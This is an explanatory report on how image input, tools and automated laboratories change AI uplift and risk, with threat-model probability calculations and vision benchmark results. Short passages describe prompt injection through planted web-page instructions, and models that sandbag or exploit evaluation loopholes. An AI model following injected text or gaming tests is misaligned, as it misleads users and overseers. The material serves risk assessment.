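# How multimodal perception and tool access change the harm potential of AI models

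## What models, tools and threat models are

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early chatbots built on these models accepted and produced only text. Newer ones also accept photographs, sound and video, and the software around them can search the web, run code, operate a desktop computer or send instructions to laboratory equipment. Researchers call each kind of input or output a modality, and a multimodal model is one that handles several. A tool is anything outside the model that it can use, from a calculator to a laboratory robot.

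Multimodal perception and tool access make AI more useful to a chemist or an engineer. They may also make it more useful to somebody planning serious harm, and they can widen the damage from an honest mistake. Assessors still disagree about how much of this potential for harm lies in the model itself and how much in what it is connected to. If most of it lies in the model, taking away a tool will change little, but if most of it lies in the connections, a safety test of the model alone will miss it.

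### Models and systems

Lawmakers and engineers have used the words "model" and "system" loosely. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and many regulations, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, many of which described the model only as part of a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these parts. The standing instructions that a developer writes for a chatbot are therefore part of the system, as is any database the chatbot searches.

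GPT-5 and ChatGPT show the difference between a model and a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from over 100 experts, classes GPT-5 as a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications.

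An invented example shows why the difference matters. A student dissolves food colouring in water at five concentrations and measures each solution with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light a liquid absorbs. The readings should rise in a straight line with concentration, but they don't. The student describes the problem to a chatbot in text. The model has only what the student noticed to work from, so it lists common causes: a dirty sample holder, an air bubble, poor mixing or a bad zero reading.

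Now suppose the student adds a photograph that shows a bubble clinging to the wall of one holder, which the student had not thought worth mentioning. The model narrows the list to one likely cause. Finally, suppose the student connects the model to the instrument. Without the student's help, the system takes a new zero reading and measures all five samples again. It finds four on the line and one off it, which confirms the diagnosis.

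All three versions have the same parameters, but they differ in how much information reaches the model and whether anything happens as a result of its output. They also differ in how much damage an error can do. A wrong guess in the typed conversation produces a wrong sentence, which the student may ignore, but with the instrument attached it could ruin the samples.

Sun and colleagues write that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." That is true on their definitions, but the danger also depends on the model, since a system connected to a spectrophotometer is no help if its model cannot interpret the readings. Of two legal cases they discuss, one points to the system as the source of the problem and the other to the model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the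 developers rather than the underlying model because parts they had added to the system had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data in training, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The personal data may have stayed in the model's weights, which changes to the service could not alter.

Companies don't always separate the model from the product in their documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters that belong to the product. A published result for a "model" may describe a model with filters and tools attached, so readers have to check what was tested.

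### How pictures and sound reach a language model

*A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) explains that before a language model processes text, software cuts it into fragments called tokens and gives each one a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the sequence. Tokens with similar meanings have similar vectors. A mechanism called attention then compares every token with the others to determine how relevant they are to one another. The models behind chatbots output a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

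A picture has to enter the same sequence. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design, which has three parts:

- A vision encoder, a network trained on images, takes in the picture and produces N vectors, each a list of D numbers.
- A projector converts each of these into a vector of length d, the length that the language model uses for its own tokens.
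- The language model processes the N converted vectors together with the vectors for the user's text, and writes its answer.

A model can process sound the same way, using a separate encoder, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

The commercial services count the results in tokens. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Image cost calculator*, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 patches. OpenAI multiplies the total of 1,024 patches by 1.2 and bills 1,229 tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shrinks large pictures and then counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Google's *Understand and count tokens* lists 258 tokens for a small picture, 263 for a second of video and 32 for a second of audio. At those rates, a minute of video comes to 15,780 tokens and a minute of audio to 1,920.

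*A Survey of Token Compression* reports that images and other non-text inputs make up over 80% of the tokens in most reasoning tasks, which gives engineers a reason to use fewer tokens per picture. Encoders usually cut a picture into squares of a fixed size without regard to what the squares contain. As a result, *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) notes, a single plain object may take up many redundant tokens, and a picture squeezed into too few tokens loses detail. The bubble in the student's sample holder is the sort of detail that might be lost. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems answered expert-level science questions well but still had trouble counting the objects in an image and reasoning about physical space. An assessor who knows only that a model accepts photographs therefore knows very little about what it can make out in them.

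Developers can add image input to an existing language model. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common two-stage training recipe. Developers first keep the language model frozen and train only the projector, which learns to convert images into a form the language model can already use. They then apply visual instruction tuning. This recipe suggests that the model may be able to use anything it learned about chemistry or machinery from text when it processes a photograph of a flask or an engine.

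Under the definitions above, adding vision changes both the model and the system. The encoder and projector are part of the model because they consist of trained parameters and work with the language model to produce a single output. The camera or upload button is part of the system.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model can only produce output, and a tool call turns some of that output into an action. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the procedure in five steps, with a question about the weather in Paris as the example:

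1. The developer's software sends the model the user's question, along with a list of the available tools and the information each one needs. One of them looks up the weather for a given place.
2. The model returns a structured request in place of an answer. It names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The software reads the request and runs the lookup.
4. The software sends the result back to the model as new input, together with the earlier conversation.
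5. The model writes a reply that gives the temperature, or requests another tool.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the tools. An email tool and a tool that starts a laboratory instrument both work this way, and differ only in the software used at the third step. Developers can also intervene at that step by having the software refuse a request, log it, or hold it until a person approves.

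How closely a developer can monitor a model's tool use depends on who runs the loop. When tools run on the developer's own machines, every request passes through the developer's code. Anthropic runs some tools itself, such as web search and code execution, and these may go through several rounds, up to a fixed limit, before the developer receives any response.

Tool results in this loop can be images as well as text, so what a model can do with tools depends partly on what it can perceive. OpenAI allows images and files as results, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* covers computer and browser tools, including one that takes a screenshot. A model that can interpret screenshots can use programs designed for people to use on a screen, with buttons and menus, whereas a text-only model would need someone to write a special connection for each program.

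Training can make the distinction between a model and its connections less clear. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful uses of certain standard tools, including those that edit files, run commands and control a desktop. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same jobs, and it recovers from errors better when using them. Although the tools are outside the model, the skill in using them is in its weights and remains there when a developer disconnects the tools.

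### Agents, scaffolds and closed loops

An agent is a model run in a loop, where it takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no supervision between steps. A single lookup hardly counts as independent action. The software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated turns is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. In *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold draws up plans and proposes actions, while the harness controls which information, tools, permissions and network connections are available. More commonly, "scaffold" covers both.

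A closed loop is a cycle in which a system designs an experiment, has it run, reads the result and designs the next one. The student's instrument would become part of a closed loop if the system chose new strengths of colouring by itself, basing each choice on the last reading. An automated laboratory in which an AI model makes those choices is called an AI-run laboratory. The loop matters because an agent that checks the result of each step may catch and recover from an error that would otherwise make the plan fail. It may also misread the result and build on the mistake.

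### Threat models and uplift

Assessors begin with a threat model, which states who could cause which harm, by what steps, with what resources and against which barriers. This gives them specific claims to test. Saying only that a system "could help with" something dangerous tells them little, since a library could help too. A skilled professional with a well-equipped laboratory needs different help from a beginner in a garage, so the same AI system may matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

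Uplift is how much an AI system improves an actor's results over what the actor could achieve without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares people who attempt a task with the system against a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. If 40 of 100 students find the fault in the dye experiment with a search engine, and 60 of another 100 find it with a multimodal chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a 50% relative increase. The result depends on the baseline, so the same system will probably show less uplift if the comparison group already has an older chatbot.

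Help matters most at the bottleneck, the step that most limits success. If the student's main problem is an unsteady hand with a pipette, a better explanation of how light passes through coloured water will not improve the readings. The student lacks tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing, seldom write down, and struggle to learn from text. The effect of adding perception and tools depends in large part on whether a model that watches through a camera can teach that skill, or a robot that does the pipetting can make it unnecessary.

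Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. It includes giving the model careful instructions, more computing time, and the tools that a determined user would connect. An assessor who tests a model without the tools its users will have does not measure what those users could do with it. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the scaffold was poor, or that the model performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so reassuring results need more scrutiny than before.

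### Three sources of harm

In a misuse threat model, the user wants to cause harm, and the danger is that the system does what they ask. Because the user could have tried without AI, the natural measure is uplift, which is how much more they can do with the system than without it. Safeguards target the request or the person, for example through refusals and limits on who gets access.

The system may also cause harm that nobody intended, by making a mistake or exceeding its instructions. For example, the student asks for a tidy set of results and the agent deletes the original readings, or the agent misjudges a photograph and runs the instrument at the wrong setting. Uplift is not very useful as a measure here because there is no malicious actor to compare with and without the system. The risk depends more on how often the system errs, what its permissions allow and whether anyone can undo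 the result.

An outsider may also mislead the model by planting instructions in material it reads, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For instance, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to recommend one supplier's dye over all the others. The user is innocent in such cases, and the system may be working normally.

This division differs slightly from the usual one. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are effects on society at large, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Their first two categories roughly match misuse and mistakes. Attacks by outsiders deserve separate treatment because they depend so directly on perception and tools. An outsider has few ways to influence a model that reads only what its user types. Web search, a shared inbox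 and a camera all expose the model to words that the user did not write. The software may label a search result as such, but the model still reads it in the same sequence as the user's request. If the result contains a planted instruction, a model with another tool can use that tool to carry it out.

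## Setting out a route to harm and calculating with it

An assessor can turn a threat model into a calculation by estimating an actor's chance of success at each stage, first without an AI system and then with it. The assessor can then work out how much a camera or a robot adds to the chance of completing the whole route.

### Naming the outcome, the actor and the stages

The outcome has to be exact enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, considers only groups of one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Because his definitions leave out states and larger groups, he suggests reading his estimate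 as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI build each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector, which is the type of attack. For cyberattacks, the standard lists of each give 560 combinations. The team drops implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. It favours types of attack that have been common in the past and keeps a few new ones that AI might make possible.

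The assessor then has to decide how finely to divide the route. Small steps are easier to estimate, and each can be matched to a test. But a long list of steps describes only one way to carry out an attack, and a real attacker may find another. An expert estimating whether a state could break into a network knows many ways in, and any list of sub-steps will miss some of them. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a stage once an expert can estimate it. They also leave out steps that would help but aren't necessary, and avoid counting one failure twice. If the student with the food colouring had one stage for "prepares clean samples" and another for "gets readings on a straight line", the same air bubble would count as a failure in both.

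### An actor's distance to harm

The same route is longer for some people than for others. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, explains this with a ladder and a gate in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, expertise, materials, premises and staff.

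Almost everyone starts with some of what a route to harm requires. A trained expert or a state has already completed some of the steps, and AI may help with others, for example by writing code or troubleshooting a failure. The assessor needs to determine what the actor would still lack. Musheno points out that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. A beginner who receives the explanation is still far from being able to cause harm, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may already have much of the rest.

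Musheno lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should measure:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold for saying that it has become possible;
2. the actor, and the part of the ladder that the actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required;
5. the human interventions and physical constraints that remain;
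6. whether the same capability could also help defenders.

He recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which takes much more work than giving the model an exam. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two less laborious kinds of test that AI developers commonly use. A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model has a specific ability that experts think would remove the obstacle to severe harm, such as the ability to make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer judged safe enough to release. An assessor learns little from this comparison if the new model will have tools that the old one lacked.

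The ladder explains well why the actor matters, but it can mislead about how stages combine. Every stage on a route is necessary, so extra skill in planning doesn't make up for missing materials, as it could if stages added up like rungs. The ladder also treats a gate as either reached or not, while an assessor usually has only a rough chance of success to work with. Probabilities handle both problems better.

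### Stages and repeated attempts

Suppose a route has three stages: planning, obtaining materials and execution. Call the chance of success at each P, M and S. If success at one stage does not change the chances at the others, the chance of completing the route is

P × M × S.

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, their product is 0.08, which gives the actor an 8% chance of success. No probability can be greater than 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest of the three. Here the smallest is the 0.2 for materials, so even perfect planning and execution would leave the actor with a 20% chance.

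People who fail at the execution stage may try again. Let e be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − e, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

S = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 27% after three attempts, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty. Each additional attempt adds less than the one before, because the actor is more likely to have succeeded already.

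Perception mainly raises e, because a model that can see a failed result may find the error before the next attempt. Righetti notes that models can often tell what went wrong from a picture of a laboratory result. Software tools such as search, code and design programs mainly raise P, the chance of arriving at a workable plan. Automation raises n. Murray and colleagues similarly distinguish capability uplift, which improves the quality of an attack, from throughput uplift, which increases the number of attacks. Each tool matches its term only approximately, since a robot that works more steadily than a beginner would raise e as well as n.

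Without automation, n depends on patience as much as on time. Righetti estimates that of the people who would put a month into such a project, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He based this on past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and checked its plausibility against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. If he is roughly right, a machine that does the tedious work could raise n for people who would otherwise give up.

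### Three configurations compared

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe any real product, actor or weapon. An actor has to plan a piece of work, obtain materials (M = 0.2) and carry out the work. The actor might have any one of three AI systems.

| System | P | e | n | Chance of success at execution | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, text only | 0.8 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.087 | 0.014 |
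| Same model with images | 0.8 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.169 | 0.027 |
| Weaker model with images and an automated laboratory | 0.5 | 0.06 | 30 | 0.844 | 0.084 |

For the strong text-only model, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.97³, or about 0.913, so the chance that execution succeeds is about 0.087. The chance of completing the whole route is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.087, or about 0.014. Adding images doubles e and almost doubles this result. The weaker model plans much worse, but with thirty attempts its user completes the route six times as often as the user of the strong text-only model. Ranking the models by planning alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

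The result still depends on the model. If the strong model ran the automated laboratory with images, the result would be 0.135, compared with 0.084 for the weaker model.

Most of the weaker system's advantage comes from the laboratory. It would score 0.017 with images but only three attempts, and 0.060 with thirty attempts but no images, again taking e as 0.03. Adding images raises the result by about 40% when the system has thirty attempts and nearly doubles it when it has three. Sight and automation partly substitute for each other here because both act on the execution stage. An actor who can make thirty attempts has less need to get each one right.

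The effects of improvements at different stages multiply in full. In Righetti's model of epidemics, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rises, even to 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the share who would want to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Testing one tool at a time can therefore miss much of the danger of a system that has several.

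Now suppose that controls on materials cut M from 0.2 to 0.02. Each result falls by a factor of ten, to 0.0014, 0.0027 and 0.0084. The user of the weaker model with the laboratory still has the highest chance, but it is now lower than the text-only model's user had before the controls. Judging whether real controls are that effective requires evidence about physical barriers. The example may also overstate the automated laboratory's advantage, since thirty attempts use more materials than three. If the larger order halved M to 0.1, the laboratory's original result would fall from 0.084 to 0.042.

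### Failures that repetition cannot fix

The formula for repeated attempts holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the student's bottle of food colouring has the wrong label, all thirty measurements will give wrong readings, however careful the student is.

Suppose that half of all cases have a flaw of this kind, which no repetition can fix, and that e is 0.12 in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.06. For the weaker model with the laboratory, the chance of success at the execution stage becomes

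0.5 × (1 − 0.88³⁰) ≈ 0.489,

and the chance of completing the route falls from 0.084 to about 0.049. A thousand attempts would not raise it above 0.05. With only three attempts the flaw hardly matters, and the strong model with images goes from 0.027 to 0.025. The simple formula is therefore most likely to exaggerate in the case of automated laboratories.

A test that reports only the average success rate can't reveal the problem, because the average is 0.06 with or without the flaw. The assessor has to run the same system on the same task many times and see whether the failures cluster. Perception may also matter more than the first calculation suggested. If images let the system find and correct the flaw in half of the affected cases, the result would recover to about 0.073.

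People also learn from failure, which pushes the result the other way. In a survey of biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters that Righetti used, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success at a difficult laboratory task after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. If every three months were an independent attempt with a 0.8% chance of success, the chances would be only 1.6% after six months and 3.2% after a year. The respondents evidently expected people to improve with practice. These are forecasts rather than measurements, but a closed loop that learned from each result would also succeed more often than this simple formula predicts.

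### When one stage affects another

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages together is also safe only if the stages are independent, and the same person usually has to get through all of them. Several experts and forecasters who reviewed a draft of Righetti's study raised this point. Anyone who succeeds at the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined, and so has a better than average chance with the practical obstacles that follow. The figure for a later stage should be the chance of success among people who have passed the earlier ones. *Estimating public health risks of infectious disease events* describes a Canadian method that public health assessors use to trace how an outbreak might develop, in which the likelihood of each event is likewise conditional on the events before it.

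The difference can be large. If half of all actors are capable and have a 90% chance of success at each of two stages, while the other half have a 10% chance at each, the average at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 81% of the capable half and 1% of the others get through both stages, which is 41% overall.

Righetti gives a similar warning about a rough calculation of his own, in which a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of error at each would succeed about 65% of the time. He writes that 65% is probably too low if the 3% is an average over people of differing skill, since a surgeon who has done ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average at the eleventh.

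With an AI system, the same person and the same model may carry out several stages. If the model makes an error when writing the plan, it may repeat it when interpreting the results, and then further attempts won't help. An assessor who treats stages and attempts as independent can therefore underestimate the chance of success when capable people pass every stage, and overestimate it when one mistake spoils every attempt.

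### Working with guesses

Few of these inputs are measured. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uncertain data, differences between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to quantify uplift in biology, or even to set a credible baseline.

Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline for each factor, which is its value for an actor who makes little or no use of AI, from historical rates and case studies. They then consider how AI would change it. The invented example also needs a baseline, because none of its results measures uplift on its own. If the same actor without AI had P = 0.4, e = 0.02 and three attempts, the chance of completing the route would be about 0.005. The uplift from the strong text-only model would then be about 0.009, or nearly one percentage point.

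For each factor, experts then give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers as a group and may revise them. A computer then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for every factor from its range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of results instead of a single figure.

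The spread can be very wide. Suppose that for the weaker model with the laboratory, P could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, M from 0.05 to 0.5 and e from 0.02 to 0.15. The chance of completing the route is 0.007 with every factor at its lowest and 0.40 with every factor at its highest. A simulation would seldom produce either extreme, since the factors would all have to be low or high at once, but reporting only a single figure of 0.084 would overstate what the assessor knows. When eleven reviewers filled in Righetti's model, their typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of possible actors, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

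Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the absolute figures. The weaker model with the laboratory has six times the chance of leading to harm that the strong text-only model has, whatever the value of M, provided M is the same for both. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that connecting a laboratory makes a system more dangerous while having little idea how dangerous it is.

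Murray and colleagues also checked whether their reviewers were paying attention. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence, from a single reviewer, that the process catches gross errors, but it can't show that the figures the expert accepted were right.

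### How many people try

Everything so far concerns one actor who has decided to act, but the danger to the public also depends on how many such actors there are. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the same approach to cyberattacks. Separating the number of actors from the number of attacks per actor matters because AI could affect them differently, by leading more people to try or by letting each of them work faster.

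In the invented example, the text-only model could contribute more to the total danger than the automated laboratory. If 100 people tried with the text-only model and five tried with the laboratory, the expected number of successes would be 1.4 for the first group and about 0.4 for the second. Each person using the laboratory is six times as likely to succeed, so the text-only group poses the greater danger once it is more than six times as large as the laboratory group.

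Righetti estimates the risk of a deliberate epidemic from how many people could cause one and how willing they are to try. He puts the number of people who could currently engineer a known virus at about 89,000, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. Very few of them would want to cause an epidemic, and he estimates the chance that any of them does at 0.15% a year. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance rises only about sevenfold, to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are graduates without specialist training, who he assumes are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The reviewers' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, but they had read his reasoning before they answered, so their agreement supports his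 estimates less than independent answers would.

Before chatbots became a concern in biosecurity, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked in *Who Should We Fear More* whether to worry more about many weak actors or a few powerful ones. In their model, every actor has to complete a series of independent steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to complete each one. They found that a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any given event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But they concluded that weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

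The number of steps in a route can determine whether strong or weak actors cause more harmful events. Suppose a strong actor has a 0.9 chance of passing each step, a weak actor has a 0.3 chance, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. With six steps, a strong actor is 729 times as likely to finish as a weak one, so strong actors cause about seven times as many events in total. With two steps, a strong actor is only nine times as likely to finish, so weak actors cause about eleven times as many. A tool that takes over whole steps for anyone who can use it, as an automated laboratory might, would shift the danger towards weak actors in the same way. An assessment that considered only experts and states would then miss the people the tool had helped most.

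## Testing what sight adds to laboratory work

The comparison of three invented systems assumed that adding images would double an actor's chance of success at each attempt. An assessor needs to measure that effect instead of assuming it. This takes some care, because a model that solves a problem when given a photograph might have solved it without one.

### What a beginner can't describe

Practical science involves many judgements by eye. An experienced chemist may notice that a liquid has turned cloudy or that a seal is crooked, and a biologist may see at once that a sample is contaminated. A beginner looks at the same things but doesn't know which to mention.

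Improving written instructions solves only part of the problem, because much laboratory knowledge is tacit. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, point out that some critical mistakes are also brief and irreversible, so analysing the experiment afterwards cannot fix them. A photograph of the result should therefore help most with mistakes that leave a visible trace.

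### A test with and without the picture

An assessor can test what sight adds by giving one model the same problems in three versions: the question with a photograph, the question with a written description of the photograph, and the question alone. Experts also answer from the photographs, and graders mark every answer without knowing who or what produced it.

The question-only version checks whether a model can answer the questions without visual input. It may be able to, because models have learned from text what usually goes wrong in a laboratory, and the wording of a question can give the answer away. *Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos* (2025) includes a check of this kind, though not for laboratory work. It tests two commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the videos and also "blind", with only the question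 text.

It also matters who writes the description. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems like the student's, with these invented results:

| What the model receives | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Question only | 25 |
| Question and a beginner's description | 40 |
| Question and photograph | 55 |
| Question and an expert's description | 75 |

The model solves 30 more problems with the photograph than with the question alone, but only 15 more than with a description a beginner could have typed. For a threat model about beginners, 15 is the relevant figure. With the expert's description, the model solves 20 more than with the photograph, which suggests that it can solve those problems once the important detail is described but fails to make out that detail in the picture. A later model with better vision might solve them without any more scientific knowledge.

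### VIALS

In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 161 tasks that require interpreting images from the life sciences. Each task pairs one or more images with a short-answer question. The images include microscope pictures, gels that separate molecules into bands, and plots of cell measurements. Some come from unpublished experiments, some from open-access papers, and some from scientific software. The team preferred messy images to the tidy figures in textbooks.

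Of the 31 specialists who contributed, 87% had doctoral-level training. One expert wrote each task, and at least one other answered it without seeing the original answer. The team kept the task only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus in later review. A language model graded the models' answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 99.9% of 4,685 responses.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first, averaging 26.5% accuracy over three runs. When Lau and colleagues required a correct answer in all three runs, every model scored under 17%.

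The three runs also show whether failures cluster, which determines how much repeated attempts can help. If a model had a 26.5% chance of success on every task and the runs were independent, it would get about 60% of the tasks right at least once and 2% right every time. But the best result was only about 40% of tasks right at least once, and far more than 2% were right every time. Some tasks are easy for a given model, and it fails others however often it tries. A user who sends the same photograph again will gain less than the simple formula for repeated attempts predicts.

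Accuracy also varied with the kind of image:

| Kind of image | Best accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 43.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Maps of plasmids (small DNA molecules) | 38.1% | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Protein structures | 33.3% | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Plots of cell measurements | 33.3% | Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 |
| Structures of small molecules | 31.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gels and blots | 30.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 |
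| Counting and measuring cells | 21.7% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

No model was best at everything. Muse Spark 1.2 came first or tied for first on plasmid maps, protein structures and the small "other" group, but it scored only 2.9% on counting cells. Each row of the table covers only 20 to 23 tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

Lau and colleagues attribute 83% to 93% of each model's errors to misreading the image, most often by counting or measuring badly. The evidence for this breakdown is limited because the language model that sorted the errors never saw the images, and its instructions described a miscount as a failure to know which objects should count. Some of the errors attributed to poor vision may therefore be gaps in knowledge.

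A second experiment gives better evidence that vision is the problem. Lau and colleagues let the models run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, without internet access. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 26.5% to 60.7%. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but couldn't apply it without examining the images more closely. Some of the gain may have come from extra computation, since the runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as many tokens. One weaker model, GLM-4.6V, did slightly worse with tools.

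A determined user could afford the extra computing. An attempt by Claude Opus 5 cost about 7 cents without tools and 92 cents with them. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first without tools but reached only 49.1% with them, in the better of its two scaffolds, so ranking systems by unaided vision would be a poor way to predict which reads images best with tools.

VIALS covers only the version of the test that includes the image. It gives no scores for a written description or for the question alone, so it's unclear how many of the correct answers depended on seeing the image. Lau and colleagues also don't report a score for experts. They describe the tasks as straightforward for specialists, who took 16 minutes on average to answer one and write out their reasons. But the team had dropped tasks on which experts couldn't agree, so an expert score on the rest would have overstated how well experts do.

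### A beginner's questions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has asked easier and more practical questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The report's image questions are based on problems a novice would meet when following written laboratory instructions, such as recognising colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. Each question consists of photographs and a message written the way a novice would ask for help.

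AISI ran three sets of these questions, and experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on them. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would. In mid-2025, AISI saw models beat the experts for the first time.

Models had passed experts on AISI's text-only troubleshooting questions a year earlier, in mid-2024. By the time of the report, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44% in biology. The text-only questions differ from those with pictures, so the one-year gap is only a rough sign of how far vision lagged behind knowledge. AISI's published results compare models with experts but don't compare the same questions with and without pictures, so they don't show how much a novice gains by sending a photograph instead of a description.

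### Whether poor vision still limits practical help

The VIALS and AISI results seem to conflict. Lau and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found that the best of them failed almost three-quarters of the tasks. AISI tested older models and found that they gave better advice than experts. Progress can't explain the difference, since the newer models did worse. Differences in the questions and marking are a more likely explanation.

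VIALS is a strict test. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to count the cells wholly inside a picture. It applied the rule about the edges correctly but counted five cases instead of six and scored zero. In another, four of the ten models called two bands equal when one was 5% stronger. Errors of this size can ruin a measurement in drug research, but they matter much less to a beginner who wants to know why nothing has grown in a dish. Even the experts who reviewed VIALS said they encountered only a third of its images weekly or daily.

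AISI's questions are closer to what a beginner would ask, but the experts earned less than half the marks on two of the three sets, so a model could outscore them and still give a lot of wrong advice. The experts also had to work from photographs. In person, they could have picked up the dish, turned it to the light and asked the beginner what had happened an hour earlier.

Wrong advice does more damage when the user can't recognise it. Lau and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. High-confidence answers were usually more accurate than the rest, but were still right at most 30% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated more than 96% of their answers as high-confidence. A specialist might catch a confident misreading, but a beginner could throw away a good sample because of it.

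On balance, weak vision still blocks only some practical help. It blocks precise readings by a model without tools, and it remains a partial barrier even with them, since the best system still failed a third of the VIALS tasks. For common faults that anyone can photograph, AISI's results are the better guide, and they suggest that models were already useful in 2025. An assessor shouldn't apply one multiplier for "images" to a whole route to harm, because sight may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds a good deal at a step where the usual failure is easy to see, and hardly at all where success depends on an exact count.

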